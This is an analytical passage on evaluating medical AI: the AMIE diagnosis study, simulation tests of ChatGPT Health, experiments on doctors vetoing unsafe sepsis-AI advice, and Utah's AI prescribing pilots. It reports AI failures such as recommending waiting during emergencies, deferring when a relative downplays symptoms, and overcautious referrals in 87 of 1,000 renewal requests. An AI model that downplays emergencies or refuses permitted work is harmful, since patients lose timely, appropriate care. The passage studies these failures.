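Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis, or one very close to it, was first on AMIE's list in 55 of 98 cases (56%), among the first three in 73 (75%) and among the first seven in 88 (90%).

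The 90% figure is a generous measure. If every list had seven entries, AMIE made 686 suggestions, about 600 of which were not the final diagnosis. Most of those do no harm, but one doctor reported that a patient became anxious after lymphoma, a blood cancer, appeared on the list.

The final diagnoses weren't fully independent of AMIE either. The patient's doctor had read AMIE's report before at least 44 of the visits, and 52 of the 98 diagnoses rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test. A doctor who has seen a plausible diagnosis on a list may be more likely to write it down. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for the 52 diagnoses without a confirming test, although it remained high for the 46 that a test confirmed.

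Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety of the plans, but the human plans were more practical and cheaper. A study of 98 patients could easily miss a moderate difference. Unlike AMIE, the patients' doctors had the medical records and could examine the patient, and they had often read AMIE's transcript.

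AMIE's estimated confidence rose during the chat whether its diagnosis was right or wrong, so it was not a guide to accuracy. A common safeguard is to hand the case to a doctor when the system's confidence is low, but this would have missed some of AMIE's mistakes because its confidence in them was high. Asking more questions didn't improve the wrong diagnoses.

### Prasad's objection

Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who often criticises weak medical evidence, objects to the *Lancet* study's phase 1 label because it had no doses to find and used none of the usual designs, such as 3+3. The best defence he can offer is that a third party could stop the chat, as doctors can stop a drug. But he thinks a phase 1 trial makes no sense for something patients already use every day. He argues that people who believe AI improves care should randomise patients to care with or without it and measure outcomes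 that matter to patients, such as 30-day survival or time in hospital.

The trial registry lists the AMIE study as an observational cohort, according to Syfrah. Doctors filled in a survey after 44 visits for which they had read AMIE's report. They found the report helpful for preparing in 33 of those visits, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether those changes were improvements.

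Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said in a press release quoted by TechTarget that such tools must prove safe and acceptable in real care before anyone tests whether they reduce doctors' workload. Peter Brodeur, its joint first author, said the results provide a basis for trials that test when doctors could supervise less closely. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, also argue for putting safety first. All four worked on the study, which Google's parent company funded.

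I think a small supervised study was a reasonable first step, partly because the trial Prasad wants would have to be very large. If one in 1,000 urgent primary care patients died within 30 days and AMIE halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A primary care trial would do better to count missed diagnoses, emergency visits or repeat appointments, which are more common than deaths and still matter to patients.

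His complaint that the models have changed by the time a paper appears is harder to answer, because one model changed halfway through this study.

### What simulated patients can reveal

The Boston study couldn't test how AMIE handles emergency patients, because the clinic had sent them elsewhere. Simulated patients can have any illness, and researchers can change one detail at a time to see its effect.

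A team at Mount Sinai in New York did this with ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that gives health advice and can read a user's medical records. The team wrote 60 cases, from minor complaints to emergencies, and had doctors decide how urgent each one was. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's sex or race and relatives' comments, which produced 960 interactions. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

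Tangermann reports in *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies* that ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home or booking an appointment in more than half of the emergencies. It also sent 64% of people who didn't need immediate care to the emergency department. When a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health was almost 12 times more likely to play them down too. That figure is probably an odds ratio, which makes the change look larger than it would in percentages.

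ChatGPT handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well, according to Fox News' *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests*. Its failures were in less clear-cut cases, such as one about asthma in which it described early signs of respiratory failure but still recommended waiting.

OpenAI replied that the test misinterpreted how people use the product, and that it keeps improving its models. The criticism has some merit because a written case gives the chatbot all the facts, while a real user might add or leave out something important. The 960 interactions also cover only 60 different cases, so they aren't 960 independent tests. But the chatbot described respiratory failure and then recommended waiting, which is a problem however people use it. The test revealed this without putting anyone at risk, and the Boston study could not have revealed it.

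The Boston patients exposed problems that simulation had missed. Fewer than half of them thought AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential, and they consistently trusted it less than the actors in earlier tests, who had no private information to protect. Older patients often typed slowly and had long lists of medicines, and many people needed help to start the chat. Simulated patients don't have trouble logging in, and their illness is normally specified in advance.

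Ufonia, a British company, makes Dora, a voice agent that telephones patients after procedures such as cataract surgery. The company has developed a more systematic way to test such systems before they reach patients. In *MATRIX* (2025), Lim and colleagues describe a simulated patient that acts out hazardous situations and a second model that checks the replies for unsafe behaviour. They tested five language models in 2,100 conversations covering 14 hazards. If the conversations were spread evenly, each model faced each hazard 30 times, and a model that passed all 30 could still have a failure rate as high as 10% on that hazard. The developers can run thousands more conversations at little cost, but these won't reveal hazards missing from the list.

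## Doctors as the safeguard: what they catch and what they miss

No physician stopped any of AMIE's 98 chats in Boston, so the study couldn't show whether a supervisor would notice a dangerous mistake. Researchers at Imperial College London tested this by deliberately giving doctors dangerous advice, using mannequins instead of patients. The test was part of their work on the AI Clinician, the sepsis system trained on hospital records. They had already tried another form of oversight, in which experts decide in advance what the system should avoid.

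### Naming the hazards first

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. They looked for each one in 984,269 data points from the Boston intensive-care database. In the table, blood pressure is the average over a heartbeat, in mm Hg. Venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

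| Situation | Hazardous treatment | Times the situation arose | Times doctors did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high venous pressure, over 10 litres of fluid already retained | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

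Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. These patients tended to be less sick in other ways, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. The records also leave out good reasons for unusual doses. Doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose after a bleed around the brain, and they may leave it low in a dying patient. The table counts decisions that experts considered dangerous, but the researchers didn't compare outcomes, so some of those decisions may have done no harm.

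The researchers retrained the AI Clinician to avoid these decisions by penalizing it 30 points for each one, a figure they reached by trial and error. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, or 2.2% of the data points. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. The four counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more than the doctors' reported total. Some decisions may fall under two hazards, or there may be an addition error.

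Retraining removed only about 6% of the original system's hazardous recommendations, because a penalty discourages a dose without forbidding it. If survival still earned 100 points and death still lost 100, the penalty was equivalent to a drop of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The policy would still recommend a hazardous dose whenever the estimated survival benefit exceeded 15 points, and offline learning tends to overestimate the benefit of rarely used doses. A program could instead block all four combinations, which would eliminate the hazardous recommendations, but a doctor would have to override the block for the patient with a brain bleed.

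Festor and colleagues conclude that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, but their off-policy estimates are hard to believe. The estimates are 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. On the scale from −100 to +100, 99.5 means that almost every sepsis patient survives, and 0 means that half die. The 2018 evaluation scored the doctors at 56.9. The retrained policy's score also includes its penalties, so nobody can tell how much of the drop from 99.5 to 90 reflects worse survival.

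### Dangerous advice at the bedside

Doctors have to catch whatever gets past the rules set in advance. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and an AI screen. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. The screen then showed the AI's doses. The doctor could revise the prescription or ask for a senior opinion, and had to say whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

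The researchers had made up the advice, which was safe for four patients and an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two. One example was a large increase in vasopressor for someone with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. The advice for the first patient was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or about 63. The study's abstract gives 92%, but that figure includes about seven cases in which the doctor let the dose through and asked for a senior opinion. Counting these as catches assumes the senior doctor would have stopped the dose, but senior doctors in the study let 17% of unsafe doses through. In the remaining cases, about six, the doctor neither stopped the dose nor asked for help.

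Experience made little difference to how often doctors stopped unsafe doses. Those with under five years in intensive care stopped 79% and more experienced doctors stopped 83%, a gap that chance could explain. The groups were similar in size, so the overall figure should be about 81%, which means one of the three percentages must be slightly off. The junior doctors made up for the gap by asking for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for the seniors. Doctors also asked for help more often after unsafe advice (57%) than after safe advice (36%).

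A colleague can also persuade a doctor to accept a dose the doctor thought was unsafe. In one of the two unsafe cases, an experimenter playing the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted a dose they had just rejected. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward, where a nurse may have worked with the doctor for years.

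Doctors changed their own prescriptions after seeing the advice in 46% of cases. The average shift in vasopressor dose was 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from what doctors had planned, so going even a small part of the way towards them changed the prescription a lot. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

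Catching dangerous advice would probably be harder on a real ward. The doctors in the study had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the AI prospectively, and chose their own dose before seeing the AI's. A third of the advice was dangerous, and extreme doses are easier to spot than slightly wrong ones.

### Did explanations help?

Developers often propose explanations as a remedy, on the theory that a doctor who sees why the system chose a dose can spot faulty reasoning. The Imperial screen showed four kinds of explanation:

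- how much better the system rated its dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death
- the five measurements that counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked, using glasses that recorded their eye movements. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Most of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Their eyes settled on each explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 19. The 2025 analysis found that doctors didn't go back to the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

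The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall. But their ratings for each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it, so a survey of users would have been misleading.

This was a weak test of explanations in one respect, because each patient came with the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The doctors never saw an explanation generated for the dangerous dose. But other experiments have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

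### When people trust the machine too much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The Imperial doctors showed fairly little of it, but results elsewhere vary widely.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

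Pathologists did much better in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist adopted the AI's error and became less accurate.

Wrong advice misled the pathologists in a tenth of their readings and the inexperienced radiologists in more than half of theirs. The difference may come from the task, the display or how obvious the errors were, so a hospital can't assume that the 83% from the Imperial simulation will hold for another tool. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. This is worrying for sepsis treatment, where nobody knows the right dose.

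### Silent running, with no results so far

The Imperial team also planned to run the AI Clinician on real patients without letting it affect their care. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in "shadow mode", or silent running, in two National Health Service trusts in London. The study protocol, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, sets out a plan to cover four intensive-care units and test mainly whether the software worked reliably.

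Senior doctors who weren't on duty would judge the advice in the background. According to the registry entry for NCT05287477, as Syfrah reproduces it, they would say what dose they would give before and after seeing the AI's, then rate the AI's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The researchers would also record missing data, delays and crashes.

This is a sensible way to find technical faults, such as a blood pressure reading that arrives an hour late. It can also show how often the system and the doctors disagree, but not who was right, because every patient gets the doctor's dose. It can't measure automation bias either, since the treating doctors never see the advice. The target was 15 participants. Even if all 15 were patients and none got a dangerous recommendation, the true share of patients who would get one could be almost one in five.

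The follow-up, NCT05748301, would show the advice on dedicated computers beside real patients in four units, with a target of 64 participants. Doctors would say whether the dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. Doctors in the simulation also answered the last question, so comparing the answers would show whether doctors are equally wary on a real ward.

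Neither study appears to have published results. The first was due to end in August 2024, according to its entry, which was last updated in October 2023. The follow-up was due to finish in June 2023, but its entry has not changed since that February, and Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* still lists it as not yet enrolling. Imperial College London's *Translational AI in critical care* describes the hazard analysis but gives no findings from silent running.

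### Systems that know when to stop

A doctor who must check every recommendation will tire of it. The system could instead handle familiar cases itself and refer the rest to the doctor, but it would need a rule for recognising unfamiliar cases.

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a simple version in which the system either commits, meaning it follows a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0, while committing can score at most 1 but has no lower limit. The system relies on its policy for cases close to familiar ones and, like SafeOpt, assumes that results change no faster than a known rate *L*.

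The algorithm always abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar cases. It divides the region into small groups of similar cases, and stops treating a group for good once

average result so far + margin of error + *L*√*n* × *w* < 0

where *n* is the number of measurements describing each case and *w* is the width of a group. The last term allows for differences within the group. Suppose the average is −0.4, the margin of error 0.5 and the last term 0.1. The sum is +0.2, so the system keeps treating. It stops when the margin falls below 0.3, which takes nearly three times as many cases because the margin shrinks with the square root of their number. The rule is therefore strict about unfamiliar patients but keeps treating familiar-looking ones until it has good evidence of harm.

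Liaw and Plaut also prove that no system can do well in some situations. Suppose all *T* cases lie at a distance *T* from anything familiar. Each treatment gains 1 point in one possible world and loses *LT* − 1 points in another. A system that never treats can't learn which world it is in, and it misses *T* points if it is in the first. A system that treats even once may lose nearly *LT* points. Either way, the possible loss grows at least as fast as the number of cases, so caution alone can't solve the problem.

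The positive result is much weaker for realistic patients. Ignoring slower-changing factors, the guaranteed average loss shrinks in proportion to *T* raised to the power −1/(*n* + 2). Halving the loss therefore takes 16 times as many cases with two measurements per patient, and about a quadrillion times as many with the AI Clinician's 48. The trusted region also grows with the planned number of decisions, because a single disaster matters less to a long-run average, but that gives a patient no reason to accept a greater risk of disaster.

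Abstaining isn't safe in sepsis either, since two of the four Imperial hazards involve too little treatment. A system that abstains has to hand the patient to someone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an algorithm that mostly follows a default and asks a mentor about unfamiliar situations. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the algorithm asks about a shrinking share of decisions over time.

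Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, built a system of this kind for simulated patients. Five neural networks each estimate the value of every treatment, and the system treats disagreement among them as uncertainty:

uncertainty = tanh(largest value of σ/|μ| across treatments)

Here μ is the average of the five estimates for a treatment, σ is their standard deviation, and tanh keeps the result below 1. The system queries an expert if the result exceeds 0.2. If the five estimates for the most uncertain treatment are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the uncertainty is 0.16 and the system continues without a query. If they are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, it is 0.31 and the system queries the expert. However, networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake, and the rule won't detect it if their estimates are close together.

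The system sent 13% of decisions to the expert, compared with 15% for a standard deep Q-network and 21% for CQL. In a 20-bed unit with hourly decisions for each patient, 13% would mean more than 60 cases a day. The system also collects uncertain cases and sends them in varied batches, so an answer could come too late for the patient concerned. Batching is therefore a poor way to supervise care, though it suits learning because the system updates itself after every 20 new answers.

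A separate set of fixed rules provides immediate protection by checking vital signs and drug conflicts before each action. All five methods in the comparison scored a perfect 1.0 for safety under these rules, so the test can't show whether asking the expert made treatment safer. The expert was also simulated, so it never got tired or distracted.

Real clinicians may also draw conclusions when a system gives no prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians using an ordinary AI with clinicians using one that withheld its less certain predictions. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall but led clinicians to miss more cases of disease, possibly because some took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

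### When the doctor vetoes a better dose

To improve on doctors, a policy must sometimes recommend a dose they wouldn't have chosen, and at the bedside that dose can look the same as a mistake. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". In their simulation, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations but also 29% of the safe ones.

Suppose a real system gives unsafe advice 2% of the time, roughly the retrained AI Clinician's rate, and doctors respond as they did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. If every safe recommendation would have helped the patient a little, the doctors' veto is worth having only if an unsafe dose does at least 17 times as much harm as a safe one does good. A potentially fatal overdose plausibly does that much harm.

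The veto gets harder to justify as the system improves. If only 0.2% of its advice were unsafe, the veto would be justified only if an unsafe dose did about 170 times as much harm. Doctors would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors after hundreds of good recommendations in a row.

Diagnosis trials suggest that doctors leave better advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI weren't clearly better than AI alone. However, written cases favour the model because they supply the facts.

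One way to reduce the conflict is to let a system choose only among doses that some doctors would already give. Such a system could still change sepsis treatment a great deal, because doctors' choices vary widely. Before seeing any advice, the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking study chose fluid rates that were on average 217 mL an hour away from the group's mean for the same patient. The hazard analysis set its threshold for the highest fluid dose at 240 mL an hour, so ordinary disagreement between doctors is almost as large as a dose the experts considered dangerous for some patients. It would still take a randomised trial to establish whether the system's choices were better.

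## Utah's prescribing pilots: reducing physician review in stages

In the Boston and London studies, a doctor could stop the AI before its advice affected a patient. Utah plans to remove that check in stages for software that prescribes medicines. At first, a doctor approves every prescription. Later, a doctor reviews each one after it has gone out, and eventually doctors review only a sample.

Utah does this through a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement in which a state suspends particular rules for one company for a limited time and watches the results. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox. The division that licenses Utah's doctors must also sign each agreement. The first prescribing agreement went to Doctronic, a start-up with a medical chatbot.

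### Renewals without an appointment

*Doctronic Final Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), a contract from October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new drug or change a dose. The 192 medicines it covers include statins, blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives, as well as some riskier drugs, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes insulin, warfarin and lithium, which need close monitoring.

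The contract excludes controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also lists injectables, ADHD drugs and pain management drugs as excluded. "Pain management drugs" presumably means opioids, because ibuprofen and several similar painkillers are on the list of permitted drugs. The state later removed two drugs from that list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them, and butalbital, a potentially habit-forming sedative in some headache pills.

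A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It recommends a renewal if the answers fit its guidelines, and passes the patient to a doctor if they conflict or the case looks complicated. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. At launch, each renewal cost $4.

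### How the review shrinks

Under the original contract, doctors would approve renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review renewals after the pharmacy had received them. After that, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Becker's reported in January 2026 that the threshold of 250 applied to each class of medicine, although the contract counted all patients together. The state has since adopted a rule close to the one Becker's described. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only if the state approves.

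Doctors were still approving every renewal in April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), although early news coverage said that the AI was already renewing prescriptions without a doctor. Since then, the state does not appear to have announced a move to the second phase or an extension of the agreement, which was due to end in October 2026.

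### Five months of renewals

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The remaining percentages are calculated within each of those groups, so the table shows them as numbers per 1,000 requests.

| The AI's decision | The doctor's view | Per 1,000 requests |
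|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
| Renew (72%) | Wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor (28%) | Agreed (69% of these) | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor (28%) | Thought it overcautious (31%) | 87 |

The 65 disagreements about renewals matter most for the later phases. The doctor may only have wanted a recent blood test, so they aren't necessarily errors. But if the AI performed the same way without prior approval, those 65 renewals would go straight to a pharmacy. The 87 overcautious referrals caused delays and inconvenience, but the state says it welcomes such caution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

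The published percentages come without case counts, so they are hard to interpret. If the 91% came from 250 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly lie between 87% and 94%; if it came from 50, between 80% and 96%.

Before the pilot, Doctronic had reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Planning urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the urgent-care figure was evidently a poor predictor of how often doctors would accept a renewal.

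### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health start a treatment. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and use a phone to scan their face from five angles. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that this takes 10 to 15 minutes and that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

The AI can choose only among approved treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, and it has to turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The state could therefore approve every possible treatment in advance.

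| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Every renewal, until a medication group reaches 250 | Every prescription for the first 100 patients, by two doctors |
| Review afterwards | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, in the original plan | Every case, for up to 500 patients |
| Sampling | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

Accounts of the acne pilot differ on the timing of reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The state and the company describe weekly reviews and then a monthly sample.

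Nolla can move to the next stage only with written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling could begin as early as the end of December 2026. Under Doctronic's original contract, the state will also track agreement with doctors, but the contract sets no minimum. Doctronic's agreement rate of 91% is below the 95% required of Nolla.

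### What 100, 250 or 500 clean cases rule out

By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3% after 100 cases without one, 1.2% after 250 and 0.6% after 500. A service that renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year with an error rate of 1.2% would make 120 serious errors a year.

Counting Doctronic's 250 cases by medication group is an improvement. The formulary has nine classes, and if these are the groups, doctors will check 2,250 renewals before every group has moved to the next stage. But the cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so 250 cases give an average of about six renewals per drug. Six renewals without an error are consistent with an error rate of almost 40%. Common drugs will make up most of the 250 cases, so a group could qualify for less review with hardly any evidence about its rarer, riskier drugs.

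For Nolla, the figure of 500 patients may overstate the evidence. If it includes the first 100, only 400 will have received a prescription that no doctor had approved, and the limit rises to 0.75%. The agreement test is also fairly loose with only 100 prescriptions. An AI that doctors agreed with 93% of the time would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement.

Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events is even weaker evidence about the AI during the first stage, because doctors can stop its mistakes before they hurt anyone. The number of dangerous prescriptions they stop would be more informative. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that nobody had notified the state of a serious safety incident. When doctors disagreed with its AI, Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate".

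### What a sample can detect

Sampling is good at finding common faults. Suppose Nolla issues 100 prescriptions a week and a doctor checks ten of them. If a software update makes one in five prescriptions wrong, the first week's sample has an 89% chance of including at least one bad one. A monthly sample would find the problem too, but perhaps three weeks later, after another 60 bad prescriptions.

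Rare errors are harder to catch. If one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the same service will issue about five of these a year. Doctors who review a 10% sample have only about a 40% chance of seeing any of them that year, whether they sample weekly or monthly. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, 29 bad prescriptions must go out. With a 5% sample, the lower end of Doctronic's range, the number is 59.

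The state therefore adds reviews that don't depend on chance. In the acne pilot, a doctor must review every reported side effect. If one is severe, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, and every prescription then needs a doctor's approval again. This is a sound fallback, but it works only if someone connects the harm to the prescription. Doctronic has to report the bad outcomes it learns of, but it may not learn that a patient bled on a renewed blood thinner if the hospital staff who treated the patient have never heard of Doctronic.

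### Agreement is not a good outcome

Suppose someone has taken the same blood pressure pill for years and it has begun to raise their potassium to a dangerous level. They feel fine and mention no recent tests. If the AI recommends a renewal and the doctor approves it, the state counts the case as a success, even though both have missed the danger.

This can happen easily because the reviewing doctor judges the case on information that the AI collected. A missing question or a wrong answer from the patient will mislead both the AI and the doctor. The doctor also sees the AI's recommendation before making a judgment, and the mammogram experiment showed how strongly that can sway people. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. Slides from the State of Utah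 list improved requirements for records among the changes to the pilot.

According to the same slides, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is somewhat reassuring, because an AI can't agree with every doctor when the doctors disagree among themselves. But agreement is a limited measure, because when two doctors disagree about a renewal, at least one is making the worse choice, and an AI can match their average without being any better.

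The state would have to measure outcomes such as blood pressure, missed doses and hospital visits to find out whether patients benefit. It said in its status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most outcome measures belong to later phases. In the third phase, the contract adds only measures of patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, although it also provides for a yearly review of clinical outcomes.

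### The state's experiment

Doctronic's AI repeats a prescription that a doctor wrote, and Nolla's picks from a short list of standard treatments, so neither explores as the Michigan urn or Oralytics did. Doctronic's proposal mentions feeding clinical outcomes back into training, so its model could learn from its patients between versions, but not by trying an uncertain treatment on them.

In these pilots, the state explores by changing how much physician review it requires. Requiring a doctor's approval currently looks safer, but Utah plans to relax that requirement, partly to learn what happens. The state's AI policy office says in its answers to the public that it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule should change.

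Utah's plan resembles the stepwise search for a stimulator setting. But a patient can report on every new setting, while Utah will see less of what the AI does with each phase. Doctors examine every case in the first phase, when the risk is lowest, and one in ten or fewer by the third.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) defends the sandbox as a way to test the rules and find out which steps protect patients and which only cause delay. That is a good reason to run an experiment, but Utah's has no comparison group. The state could learn much more by sending a random share of requests through the ordinary process, much as Oralytics kept a minimum share of sessions without prompts.

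### The dispute over the pilots

The state and the companies argue that patients need easier access to care. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. A $4 prescription renewal, available at any hour, could help someone who would otherwise run out of pills.

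Doctronic also cites estimates that missed medication costs the United States $100 billion to $300 billion a year. Those estimates overstate what the pilot could save, because people also miss medicines due to side effects, cost or forgetfulness, and faster renewals mainly help those whose prescriptions have expired.

The strongest opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

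The state refused the next day. It said that doctors were still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that it could cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's main worry is about later phases. The complaint about consultation is also hard to dismiss, because Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI policy office and comments on new proposals.

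John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association (AMA), warned that AI without a doctor's input "poses serious risks" to patients and doctors. Critics fear that people with addictions will trick the system or that it will miss subtle warning signs. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who, during a renewal, mentions a headache or rash that the drug may or may not have caused.

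The state replies that the system can't dispense controlled drugs and must ask about side effects every time. Outside testers found weaknesses when they attacked the system, but the state judged that ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. Doctronic adds that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. That is a fair point, because the AI may compare well with those renewals even if it compares badly with a careful appointment. But Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Politico that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which no pilot of this size could show.

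Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised two further objections in *JAMA Health Forum*, according to TechTarget. One was that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures someone. The state answers that patients keep every right to sue, that each prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and that companies must self-insure or carry malpractice insurance. It has also had Doctronic's terms changed to clarify liability.

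That covers compensation better than professional discipline. The state tells the public that licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched". Yet in the Doctronic contract, the licensing division agrees not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who is named as the prescriber but relies on the AI and has no contact with the patient. An injured patient could still sue, but the state has largely given up its power to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI.

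Mello also worries about scope creep, in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at first. So far the state has mostly tightened the Doctronic pilot, by removing two drugs and counting the 250 prescriptions by group. But the contract lets the office's director approve changes in writing after consulting the licensing division, and changes to the model also raise federal questions.

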